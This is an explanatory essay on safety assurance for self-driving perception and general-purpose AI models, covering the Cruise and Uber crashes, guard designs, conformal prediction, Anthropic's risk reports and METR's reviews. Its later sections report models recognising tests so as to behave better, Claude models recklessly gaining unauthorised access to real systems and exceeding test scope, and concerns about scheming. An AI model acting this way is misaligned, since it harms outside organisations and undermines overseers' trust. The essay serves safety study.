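*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) gives a similar timeline for the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023. The robotaxi tracked the woman as she walked across its lane and stopped in the next one, with oncoming traffic blocking her way. Almost two seconds before a human-driven Nissan hit her, the software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for the possibility that they might collide.

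After the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the robotaxi tracked her only intermittently. She entered its lane 0.78 seconds before it struck her, and braking immediately could still have avoided contact. The robotaxi braked hard only after the impact and stopped with her underneath. A side camera had her legs in view throughout, but the robotaxi misclassified the collision as a side impact. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, it set off again to pull over. It dragged her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph and stopped because a wheel was slipping.

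The robotaxi's fallback was to pull over. Engineers call the goal of such a fallback a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman notes that the term means only a stable stop and does not guarantee the lowest risk. Such a fallback is safe only if the vehicle's model of its surroundings is correct, and this robotaxi's model did not include the person under the car.

Cruise staff called the situation an "insane hypothetical". Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included it. They would still expect training to cover other objects going under the wheels, such as traffic cones, but the system would then have to generalise from cones to people, which is difficult. Koopman thinks the robotaxi should not have moved again without permission from its remote staff, because it had recently tracked a pedestrian who had probably been in a collision and then disappeared. Developers could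 adopt a general rule like this without foreseeing this particular accident.

### Where the guard gets its picture

In the 2025 version of their report, Bloomfield and Rushby compare several ways to combine guards with learned perception. The main ones are:

| Design | What is assured | What is not assured | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared picture: the guard uses the main system's picture | The guard's logic | The picture, and therefore safety | No false alarms from conflicting pictures, but no protection if the picture is wrong |
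| Separate pictures: the guard has its own learned perception | The guard's logic | Both pictures | False alarms when the pictures differ |
| Merged picture: several perception systems build one picture | The picture, but only weakly | That the systems fail separately and that merging adds no errors | Fewer conflicts, but errors from merging can cause missed dangers or needless stops |
| Simple backup: conventional sensing and emergency braking | Protection from a narrow class of collisions | Protection from everything else | False alarms and abrupt stops |
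| Specialised backups: one for each narrow set of conditions | Each backup in its own conditions, if the right one is active | Protection from hazards that no backup covers | Fewer false alarms and gentler responses, but more to assure |

Guards that enforce safe-distance rules often share the main system's model of the surroundings. A guard with its own model can use a simpler one. It might put a generous safety margin around each object instead of classifying it. That might have helped in the Uber case, where changing classifications caused much of the trouble. Bloomfield and Rushby caution that although a simpler model seems more trustworthy, credible evidence for this is hard to provide. Merging the two models avoids choosing between them, but Uber's car already merged data from three types of sensor, using a crude set of priorities. Better ways of merging exist, but nobody yet knows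 how to assure them.

The simple backup provides the strongest assurance. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) suggests a backup like the automatic emergency braking that the United States will require on new cars and light trucks by September 2029. With a simple sensor such as radar, engineers could strongly assure it for a limited task, such as preventing forward collisions on highways at under 80 mph. But that would address only some accidents. One study sorted human drivers' accidents into 37 categories, and the American Automobile Association found that current emergency braking did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections. A sudden stop can also cause a rear-end collision. And if the backup is easily triggered, the main system must avoid some safe manoeuvres that would set it off.

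Some engineers would argue that the exact cause of an emergency matters little in the last second, because the car can only brake or swerve. That would make a backup's task much easier, if it could always choose correctly between the two. Uber's Volvo had factory-fitted emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but Uber had switched it off while its own system was driving. The braking was designed to avoid or soften collisions at up to 43 mph, which was about how fast the car was going.

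Specialised backups would respond less crudely. In city traffic, a car's backup might use radar and emergency braking. On a highway, it might use cameras with conventional image processing to look further ahead and slow down earlier. A selector would decide which backup is active, so it would need assurance too. Bloomfield and Rushby think the selector's task may be simple enough that it doesn't need machine learning, or that machine learning could be trusted to do it.

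They also recommend putting an unassured safety system between the main system and the backup. Suppose the main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The backup, which cannot identify the object, would brake hard at the last moment. The middle system could change lanes earlier as a precaution. If it prevented, say, nine out of ten emergency stops, passengers would have a much smoother ride. The safety argument would still rest on the backup, so nobody would have to prove the nine-out-of-ten figure to a high standard. Nuclear plants similarly use a limitation system to reduce how often the assured shutdown system has to act.

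### Checking the picture indirectly

A monitor can check some of a vision system's output against what should be in view. Rushby suggests using satellite navigation and a map to work out which landmarks the system should detect, such as a petrol station on the left and a postbox on the right, and checking that it reports them. This would reveal a vision system that had stopped working or was making severe errors, but it could not check for missed pedestrians, because they are not on the map. Uber's car continually matched its surroundings to a detailed map to confirm its position, and it reported no sensor or system failure on the trip that ended in the collision.

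Familiarity checks, which flag states that a system never encountered in testing, have an extra weakness here because they compare states as the perception system reports them. If the perception system reports a pedestrian as a bicycle in the next lane, the check classifies the situation as familiar.

Predictive processing builds a check into perception. A predictive system starts with its current model of its surroundings, predicts what the sensors will report next, and uses the error to correct the model. Many neuroscientists think human perception works in a similar way. Most machine perception systems instead start with sensor data and work out which objects produced it.

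Rushby's web page at SRI explains the method with the example of finding a traffic lane. Suppose the system's current picture places the lane marking 1.8 metres to the left, with a typical error of 0.1 metres, and a new camera image places it at 2.4 metres, with a typical error of 0.3 metres. Bayes' rule gives the more precise estimate nine times the weight, so the corrected position is 1.86 metres. A few images of worn or missing markings therefore change the estimate very little. Other parts of the system can contribute general knowledge, for instance by checking that anything classified as a boat has water around it.

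When a prediction error is too large for this kind of correction, it is called a surprise, and a slower process looks for an explanation. If a vehicle ahead suddenly disappears from the picture, the slower process might infer that something undetected is hiding it, such as a white lorry against pale clouds. It would add the lorry to the picture and make the car drive more cautiously. Bloomfield and Rushby based this example on a Tesla crash in Taiwan in 2020. The pedestrian in the Cruise accident also disappeared from the picture, and a system designed to explain disappearances might have kept looking for her.

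Small prediction errors show that the system's picture of the world agrees with its sensors, but not that the picture is correct. If the sensors miss a pedestrian who is already missing from the picture, the miss produces no prediction error. The method can also be slow to accept a real change because it gives so much weight to its expectations. Rushby calls the proposal "highly speculative". Bloomfield and Rushby claim only modest confidence for it, though that might be enough for the layer between the main system and the backup.

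### Why diverse sensors are not enough

Suppose two perception systems each miss one pedestrian in 10,000. If they fail independently, both will miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million encounters. To confirm that rate directly with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 300 million encounters without a joint miss. Bloomfield and Rushby say there is no feasible way to avoid this testing by proving that the failures are independent. They also see no strong reason to expect independence, since some scenes may be hard for both systems.

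The theorem about two-channel systems avoids the need for independent failures, but it requires justified confidence that one channel has no faults, which nobody has for learned perception. Engineers can still test for a modest degree of independence. If each system misses one pedestrian in 100, about 30,000 encounters without a joint miss would support a joint miss rate of at most one in 10,000. Tests can also show that two systems tend to fail together. Diverse sensors are worth having, but they support only modest claims.

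### Perception contracts

Another approach is to state how wrong perception may be and prove that the car is safe within that limit. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define a perception contract as a rule that gives, for each true state of the world, the set of readings the perception system may produce. It must meet two conditions:

- Conformance: in the states and surroundings covered, every actual reading is in the permitted set.
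- Correctness: if the controller receives any reading in the permitted set, the system stays within a safe region.

For example, a contract might require the reading to be between 36 and 44 metres when the true gap to the car in front is 40 metres. Engineers can prove correctness, because it concerns the controller and the physics of the car. So far they have only tested conformance, because they have no usable mathematical description of how every street, in all light and weather, produces a camera image and then a reading.

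The contract is thus another assumption in an assume-guarantee argument. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) objects that engineers cannot use contracts to determine how safe a system is when its perception violates them. Many guarantees leave the assumption unstated. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a survey of research on computer-controlled physical systems, found that researchers state their assumptions about perception less often when they guarantee safety than when they guarantee performance.

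The true gap is unknown while a car is moving, so Miao and colleagues use the contract in reverse. Their program estimates which true states could have produced each reading, and the controller responds to the most dangerous of them. If a reading of 40 metres could come from any gap between 35 and 45, the controller acts as if the gap were 35. They tested this on simulated cars with cruise control in various weather conditions. The original system became unsafe in 45 scenarios, and the correction kept the car safe in 33 of them (73%). Journeys in the corrected scenarios took only 2.8% longer on average, so the car was not simply stopping whenever a reading was uncertain.

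Miao and colleagues suspect that the other 12 failed because the estimated set did not always include the true state. They had to use another neural network to learn those sets from data, so the correction is useful but contains an unassured component.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can put a number on conformance. It works with any perception system, however opaque. To limit the error in measured distances, for example, engineers could do the following:

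1. Run the system on 99 examples where they know the true distance, and record the errors.
2. Sort the errors by size and take the 95th smallest. Suppose it is 3.1 metres.
3. Predict that the next error will be no more than 3.1 metres.

The prediction has at least a 95% chance of being right if the 99 errors and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could occur is equally probable. The next error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, and in at least 95 of those cases it is no larger than the limit. In general, with n examples and a permitted failure rate of α, engineers use the error whose rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up:

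P(next error ≤ chosen limit) ≥ 1 − α

This probability is an average over possible sets of examples as well as over future cases. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) gives the distribution of the success rate once the examples are fixed. With 99 examples and a 95% target, the success rate typically varies by about two percentage points either way. The guarantee also doesn't apply to each kind of case separately. If nine out of ten examples come from daytime driving, the limit could hold 99% of the time by day and only 60% at night and still meet the target overall.

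The method is also subject to the limits of testing. To limit the failure rate to one in a million, it needs at least 999,999 examples with known answers, because a smaller set has no error of the required rank.

A pedestrian whom the system never detects has no measured distance, so missed objects need a different calculation. An object detector gives each possible object a confidence score and discards those below a threshold. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, choose the threshold with a method called conformal risk control. If the loss for each image is the share of its objects that the detector misses, engineers take the highest threshold for which

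(sum of the losses on n images + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 allows for the worst case, in which the detector misses everything in the next image. The expected loss on that image is then at most α. Andéol and colleagues assume that all the images are independent draws from the same source, which is stricter than exchangeability. The threshold must also go low enough for the detector to find every object, which is impossible if the detector never proposes some of them.

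Successive images from a moving car are not exchangeable, because each resembles the one before. Engineers could set a separate limit for each moment, but being 95% sure of 50 moments together would require 99.9% confidence at each, which would make the limits very wide. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) instead treat a whole run as one example. They also set different limits for different parts of the track, since perception is worse near corners.

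Geng and colleagues applied this to a tenth-scale racing car that steers round a corner using lidar. They used half of 4,000 runs to set the limits and half to test them. The target was for errors to stay within the limits throughout 95% of runs, and they did so in 97.5% of the test runs. Geng and colleagues then calculated every position the car could reach with errors within those limits, and verified that it would stay at least 21 centimetres from the walls. The calculation took more than 200 hours. Each run lasted five seconds, and the target allows perception to exceed its limits in one run out of twenty, which would be 36 runs in an hour of driving. Most of these lapses might be harmless, but a road car would need a far stricter target.

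Weather breaks exchangeability too, because fog can last for a whole journey. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) tested a general-purpose object detector with a target of missing no more than 20% of objects. The detector missed 25.1% in fog when it used a single threshold for all weather, and between 28% and 36% at night when it used a threshold set on clear days.

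Setting a separate threshold for each condition brought the misses back within the target. This produced between 1.6 and 6.2 false alarms per image in fog, rain, snow and sand, but between 43 and 117 at night. A guard that braked for all of those would make the car unusable at night. A detector trained for night driving should do better, but the guarantee would still hold only if the car used the right threshold for the conditions. Taylor and colleagues tried to identify the weather from camera images alone, but their estimators could not reliably identify fog.

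## General-purpose AI models

General-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind Claude and ChatGPT, are large neural networks that companies train on enormous amounts of text and other data, then offer for almost any task a person could do at a computer. Many work as agents, which carry out long tasks by running programs, browsing websites and sending messages. For most of what these models do, nobody has a set of right answers, so engineers can't count errors as they can when they check recordings for people a pedestrian detector missed.

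In a self-driving car, ordinary software surrounds the neural networks, and engineers can often base the safety argument on that software. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) places AI systems on a scale from "AI just does perception" to "AI does everything". Near the "AI does everything" end, the ordinary software is little more than a wrapper around the model, so engineers have very little to assure besides the model itself.

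Bloomfield and Rushby also point out that a language model has huge numbers of defects, each of which rarely causes a failure. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has 10,000 defects and each causes a failure once in 100 million uses. Together they cause a failure about once in 10,000 uses. Finding and fixing 100 of them would lower the failure rate by only 1%.

A robotaxi company can say which streets its cars will drive on. A general-purpose model has no comparable operational design domain, because customers keep finding new uses for it and no team could list the hazards of every use. Developers also have no agreed property to check, because nobody has defined harm or a good answer precisely enough. Bloomfield and Rushby say that people judge the correctness of much office work by "I know it when I see it".

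A model may also detect signs that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better than it otherwise would. The *Risk Report* (August 2026) from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Suppose a well-behaved model passes a safety test 99% of the time and a badly behaved one passes 20% of the time. On Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure of evidence, described earlier, a pass then scores 0.66. If the badly behaved model recognises the test and also passes 99% of the time, a pass scores zero, as does every further pass on the same kind of test.

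### What developers claim

Developers and researchers have proposed three main kinds of top claim for these models. The table applies them to one harm, a model breaking into a company's computer network.

| Claim | What follows if it is true | What it leaves open | How predictable it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability | Nobody can use the model to do this, even if thieves steal a copy | Every other harm | Good while the model is far from having the ability, poor once it is close |
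| The safeguards hold | Nobody can use the model to do this while the safeguards are on | Stolen copies, and any use without the safeguards | Moderate against known tricks, poor against new ones |
| The model is not misaligned | The model will not set out to do this, or other harm, against people's intentions | Deliberate misuse and honest mistakes | Poor |

For a single harm, the strongest claim is that the model is unable to cause it. A model that cannot break into a network at all also cannot be made to do so when safeguards are in place, so good evidence of inability also supports the weaker claim that the safeguards will prevent the harm. Once the model gains the ability, only the weaker claim can still be true, and the developer needs new evidence about its filters, security and staff.

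The claim about misalignment does not fit on the same scale, because a well-intentioned model might still be tricked and a badly misaligned one might be too weak to do any damage. The claim's breadth makes it attractive, since it covers harms nobody has listed, but also hard to justify, since it concerns the model's conduct in every situation it might meet.

Claims about safeguards can fail without anyone noticing. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised an earlier rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a gap in a classifier, a program that screens what users ask and what the model answers. The gap had lasted eleven months before the company noticed.

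### Why a claim of inability expires

Evidence that a model cannot do a task consists mostly of failed attempts. Suppose testers give a model a dangerous task 50 times and it fails every time. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts on average has about a 60% chance of failing all 50. If someone then runs the same model 300 times, it has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Users may also find better instructions or tools than the testers did, so a claim of inability can turn out to be false even if the model never changes.

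New models pose a larger problem because their capabilities are growing quickly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that public models could complete some software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, with a 50% success rate. It estimated that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. If the same trend applied to a dangerous task that would take an expert 200 hours, then in a little over ten months models would have an even chance of completing it. A developer would have to withdraw its safety claim before then, because a model that succeeds one time in ten is already dangerous.

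Tests also become too easy to show where a model's abilities end. In June METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5, then a new Anthropic model, 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based that judgement partly on the general trend and a small amount of information from Anthropic, because the tests alone could no longer support it.

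One risk Anthropic assesses is that a model that automates research and development could cause a catastrophe. In February 2026 the company put this risk at "very low" for Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion but not with the case for it. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey was too small and badly framed, and found that the summary had counted a missing answer as a "no". The argument also left out the possibility that AI greatly accelerates research before fully automating it.

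METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. The conclusion was probably true, but the case did not justify it.

The claim had weakened by the autumn. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. That was only nine months after the "very low" rating,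 so an assurance case of this kind should carry an expiry date. Aircraft makers can spend years on a case because the aircraft changes little in that time.

### The claim that misalignment risk is low

A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that misalignment in the models Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025 posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe. By August 2026 the company's rating had risen to "low". Anthropic's argument for that rating has eight main claims, which in plain words are:

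1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal.
2. Misalignment that Anthropic knows about will cause little expected harm.
3. Severe misalignment that runs through all of a model's behaviour, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
4. Unnoticed misalignment that appears only in some contexts will cause little expected harm.
5. If known or context-dependent misalignment did threaten a catastrophe, safeguards would be likely to prevent it.
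6. If the misalignment ran through all of a model's behaviour, safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe.
7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which a catastrophe could happen.
8. The risk that somebody has deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

The seventh claim is Rushby's premise that the list of hazards is complete, and Anthropic deserves credit for stating it openly. But it is much harder to support for a general-purpose model than for an aircraft, which has many similar predecessors.

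The third claim rests on four others, about Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, the training of these models, and direct tests of their alignment. Each of the four supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but together they are supposed to justify "very unlikely".

How strongly several lines of evidence together support the claim that a model is sound depends on how independent they are. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assessor starts with even odds, and that each of four lines of evidence is four times as likely to appear if the model is sound as if it is misaligned. If the four are independent, the chance of hidden misalignment falls to 0.4%. If they all share one weakness, such as relying on tests that a misaligned model would recognise, they count as a single line of evidence and the chance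 is 20%. The real degree of independence presumably lies somewhere between. For example, experience with earlier models is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed misalignment in them.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July, but for a different reason (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They relied mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

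The reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, so the "low" rating is weak evidence by itself. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

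Their reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement. If the risk is low mainly because the models are not capable enough, the claim about misalignment depends on that inability and will lose this support once the models become capable enough. Anthropic will then have to rely on its evidence about safeguards and alignment, which METR found inadequate.

### Test incidents in 2026

A safety test needs an assurance case too, because the test can do harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet.

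The second of Rushby's four claims, that the assumptions are true of the world, did not hold. Isolating the test should have protected outsiders, as the drone's tether did. The models were also running without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models, as is normal in such tests, so those safeguards could not help when the isolation failed.

The false assumption explains why outsiders were harmed, but not why the models acted as they did. Anthropic found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

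Anthropic had previously been less clear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a critic's list that includes a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed the misconfiguration and denied that the incidents were evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from this position, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that it could have handled the matter better.

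A separate incident suggests that the misconfiguration is not the full explanation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test in which it was supposed to retrieve data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The testers knew about the connection but wrongly expected the model to stay within the task.

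The four earlier incidents suggest a danger that a model will mistake reality for a test and do things it would otherwise avoid. People usually worry about the opposite, that a model will behave well because it has recognised a test. Making tests more realistic does not remove the first danger, and telling models that real surroundings are simulated may make it worse.

Anthropic's search for further incidents shows how hard it is to justify claiming there are no others. Anthropic found the first three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, or records of test runs. The scan missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access, and this set contained the fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using a filter to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

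Finding all four incidents is useful evidence, because a poor search would probably have missed at least one. But four out of four shows, with 95% confidence, only that the search catches about half of such incidents or more. All four also came from one partner's tests, so the search might do worse on other kinds of incidents.

### Making the use safe

In October 2025, before any of these incidents came to light, Bloomfield and Rushby argued that the AI industry was working on the wrong problem. They consider aligning opaque models intractable and want engineers to build systems that use AI safely without relying on the AI itself to be safe. They argue that regulators should look at the whole system in its setting and require outside monitoring, diverse components, partitions between them and fail-safe mechanisms.

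Their approach works best when a system has a definite purpose. Suppose a haulage company uses a language model to plan its deliveries. Its engineers can list what could go wrong and decide how dependable the system must be. They can then use ordinary software to reject any plan that overloads a lorry or keeps a driver driving too long. As with the drone, this check works even if nobody understands how the model produces its plans.

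Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that correctness is hard to specify and check for a general assistant. They expect the checking to require more AI in many cases, which brings back the problem of guards that rely on learned perception. Some harms occur even when the model does what its user asked, such as when it accurately answers a criminal's dangerous question. A company that releases a general-purpose model cannot design a guard for every use, and many of its customers lack the skill and information to design their own.

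Bloomfield and Rushby also wrote that the dangers of artificial general intelligence were remote, because current technology was "a long way from delivering" real intelligence. They urged policymakers to concentrate on what they call AFGI ("fairly good" or "fairly general" intelligence), only a little more powerful than what was available then. A year later that forecast looks much too confident. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research.

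The argument for outside checks does not depend on the forecast. The 2026 incidents involved roughly the kind of model Bloomfield and Rushby worried about, and proper isolation would have prevented the four caused by the misconfiguration. But faster progress makes their programme harder to carry out, because a check that is adequate for this year's model may be too weak for next year's.

### Looking inside the model

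The argument for assuring the model itself is that outside checks are weak. A model may work in thousands of settings that its developer never sees, and its own dispositions are the only protection present in all of them. Developers use alignment training to give a model good dispositions, and interpretability researchers study the activity inside the network to try to find out whether the training worked. In principle, their research could reveal a model that behaves well only because it has recognised a test. It could also give assessors a basis for confidence in fault-freeness that testing alone cannot provide.

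Interpretability is not yet good enough for this. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey explained that Anthropic's interpretability team was moving away from trying to fully explain neural networks and towards safety work that could prove useful within 18 months. The team had found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but had made better progress in translating a network's internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, but the team did not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

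Nobody can yet make an assurance case for a model's alignment that meets Bloomfield and Rushby's standard of near-complete understanding, and Lindsey's account suggests that nobody will soon. Partial knowledge can still be useful. A tool that catches half of all hidden misalignment would halve the chance that misalignment goes unnoticed, provided somebody can show that it works equally well on new models and on kinds of misalignment nobody has seen.

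### Guaranteed Safe AI

A third group of researchers wants mathematical guarantees. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose building AI systems from the start so that somebody can prove them safe. Their proposal has three parts:

- A world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects the world.
- A safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
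- A verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, in a form that others can check.

This is assume-guarantee reasoning with much more ambitious assumptions. RSS requires only a few numbers about how cars brake and accelerate, whereas the world model for a general assistant would have to cover whatever the assistant's words and actions might lead people to do.

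Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a reservoir. The specification says that the probability of water overtopping the dam in any year must be at most one in 10,000, and the verifier proves this from a model of rainfall and rivers. If there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong about extreme floods, the argument supports a limit of only about 1.01%, because the dam might overtop whenever the model is wrong. The proof removes nearly all the doubt about the controller, so almost all the remaining doubt is about the weather, and engineers could lower the limit by gathering more evidence about floods.

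Critics concentrate on the world model and the specification. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* and *Formal Verification is Overrated* argue that proofs about symbols may not carry over to the physical world and that some specifications would require scientific knowledge nobody has. Both objections are strong against a guarantee for a general-purpose model in unrestricted use, but weaker against one for a reservoir, where engineers already test their models against records.

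The British research agency ARIA set up Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme led by Dalrymple, to develop the idea. One aim was to use powerful AI to help build a "gatekeeper", a system that would check the actions of other AI systems in a particular field. This would make the proposal more like Bloomfield and Rushby's, because the proof would cover the gatekeeper and one defined use instead of the whole model.

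Of the three parts of Guaranteed Safe AI, the verifier has become much easier to build, since AI models can now write long proofs that a computer can check. The other two, the world model and the safety specification, remain the obstacle. In late 2026 Guaranteed Safe AI is still a research programme for general-purpose models. The claims in Anthropic's August report are judgements of likelihood, using terms such as "likely" and "somewhat unlikely", rather than proofs.

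### Criticism of frontier safety cases

Specialists in traditional safety engineering object to how AI researchers have borrowed their methods. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examines safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. It finds that these cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe to deploy because its developer has tested it and found nothing wrong. In aerospace, the argument begins with the design and continues until the aircraft leaves service. Aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

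They also criticise a published template in which test evidence directly supports the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, because the template leaves out the reasoning between the two. Assurance 2.0 would separate "the model failed these tests" from "the model poses no risk", and whoever writes the case would have to defend the step from one to the other, including the assumption that the testers tried as hard as an attacker would.

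Feakins and colleagues add that AI researchers justify safety cases by their success in other industries, and that this justification fails if the researchers leave out the methods behind that success. The criticism is fair, but adopting those methods would not fully close the gap with other industries. An engine designer knows why a thicker blade survives a bird strike, whereas an AI developer can record every decision about training data and still be unable to show how those decisions produced a particular disposition. A record of the whole development process would help reviewers find mistakes, such as the gap in the classifier, more than it would help them predict the model's behaviour.

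In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) doubts that formal cases are the right thing to ask for yet. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote the piece in a personal capacity, thinks companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She would rather have outside investigators form hypotheses about the risks, gather evidence in many ways and publish as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy what works, independent scientists could reach their own conclusions, and everyone could judge how good the evaluators were.

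Commercial secrecy limits how well outsiders can review the evidence. When METR assessed research at Anthropic, it could publish its main conclusions about risk, but the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the main question. Rushby's remedy for confirmation bias is to use several reviewers with different points of view, but outsiders cannot serve as reviewers if they cannot see the evidence.

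### Whether the decision-makers understand the case

Even a sound case does little good if the people who rely on it do not understand it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, observe that a good safety case used to show that its authors understood their system, because they could not have written it otherwise. That inference is now weaker because companies are in more of a hurry, which leaves less time for scrutiny, and because AI can produce documents that look coherent even if no person understands them.

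Barrett and colleagues want a decision-maker's understanding to be a claim with its own evidence. The decision-maker would sign a statement, structured like a small assurance case, that he or she adequately understands the decision, how it is framed, the system in its setting, and the argument that the system is safe. Tests would show whether the person can explain each of these, reason about it, use it to make predictions, challenge it, and revise it when new evidence arrives. The statement would also record what the person does not understand and whether that matters.

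They also ask authors to list the case's "felicitous falsehoods", the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term for simplifications that are not strictly true but true enough for the purpose. One example would be the assumption that every trial has the same chance of failure, on which the survival formula depends. This assumption is harmless for many machines but badly wrong for a model that behaves differently under test, and a decision-maker who knew about it would have a chance of noticing the problem.

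Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. To address the danger that the agent might scheme, or secretly work against its users, they started from Google DeepMind's published safety argument about scheming and treated it as a case for one component of the larger system. Working through the method led them to change the decision, the system and the argument, which suggests that its effects go beyond documentation. They also concluded that customers need such component cases for the models they buy, and that developers do not currently provide them. Without one, a customer who follows Bloomfield and Rushby's advice has to design guards for a component that its supplier has explained very little about.

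The evidence for the method is still thin. The researchers played the roles in the invented company themselves, and nobody has yet taken the tests of understanding they devised. An executive might also pass every test and approve a dangerous model, because the tests measure understanding of the case, and the case may be wrong. The tests would be most useful for identifying a decision-maker who cannot say what the argument depends on. Barrett and colleagues suggest that discovering that nobody can understand the most advanced systems may itself be useful to whoever has to decide.
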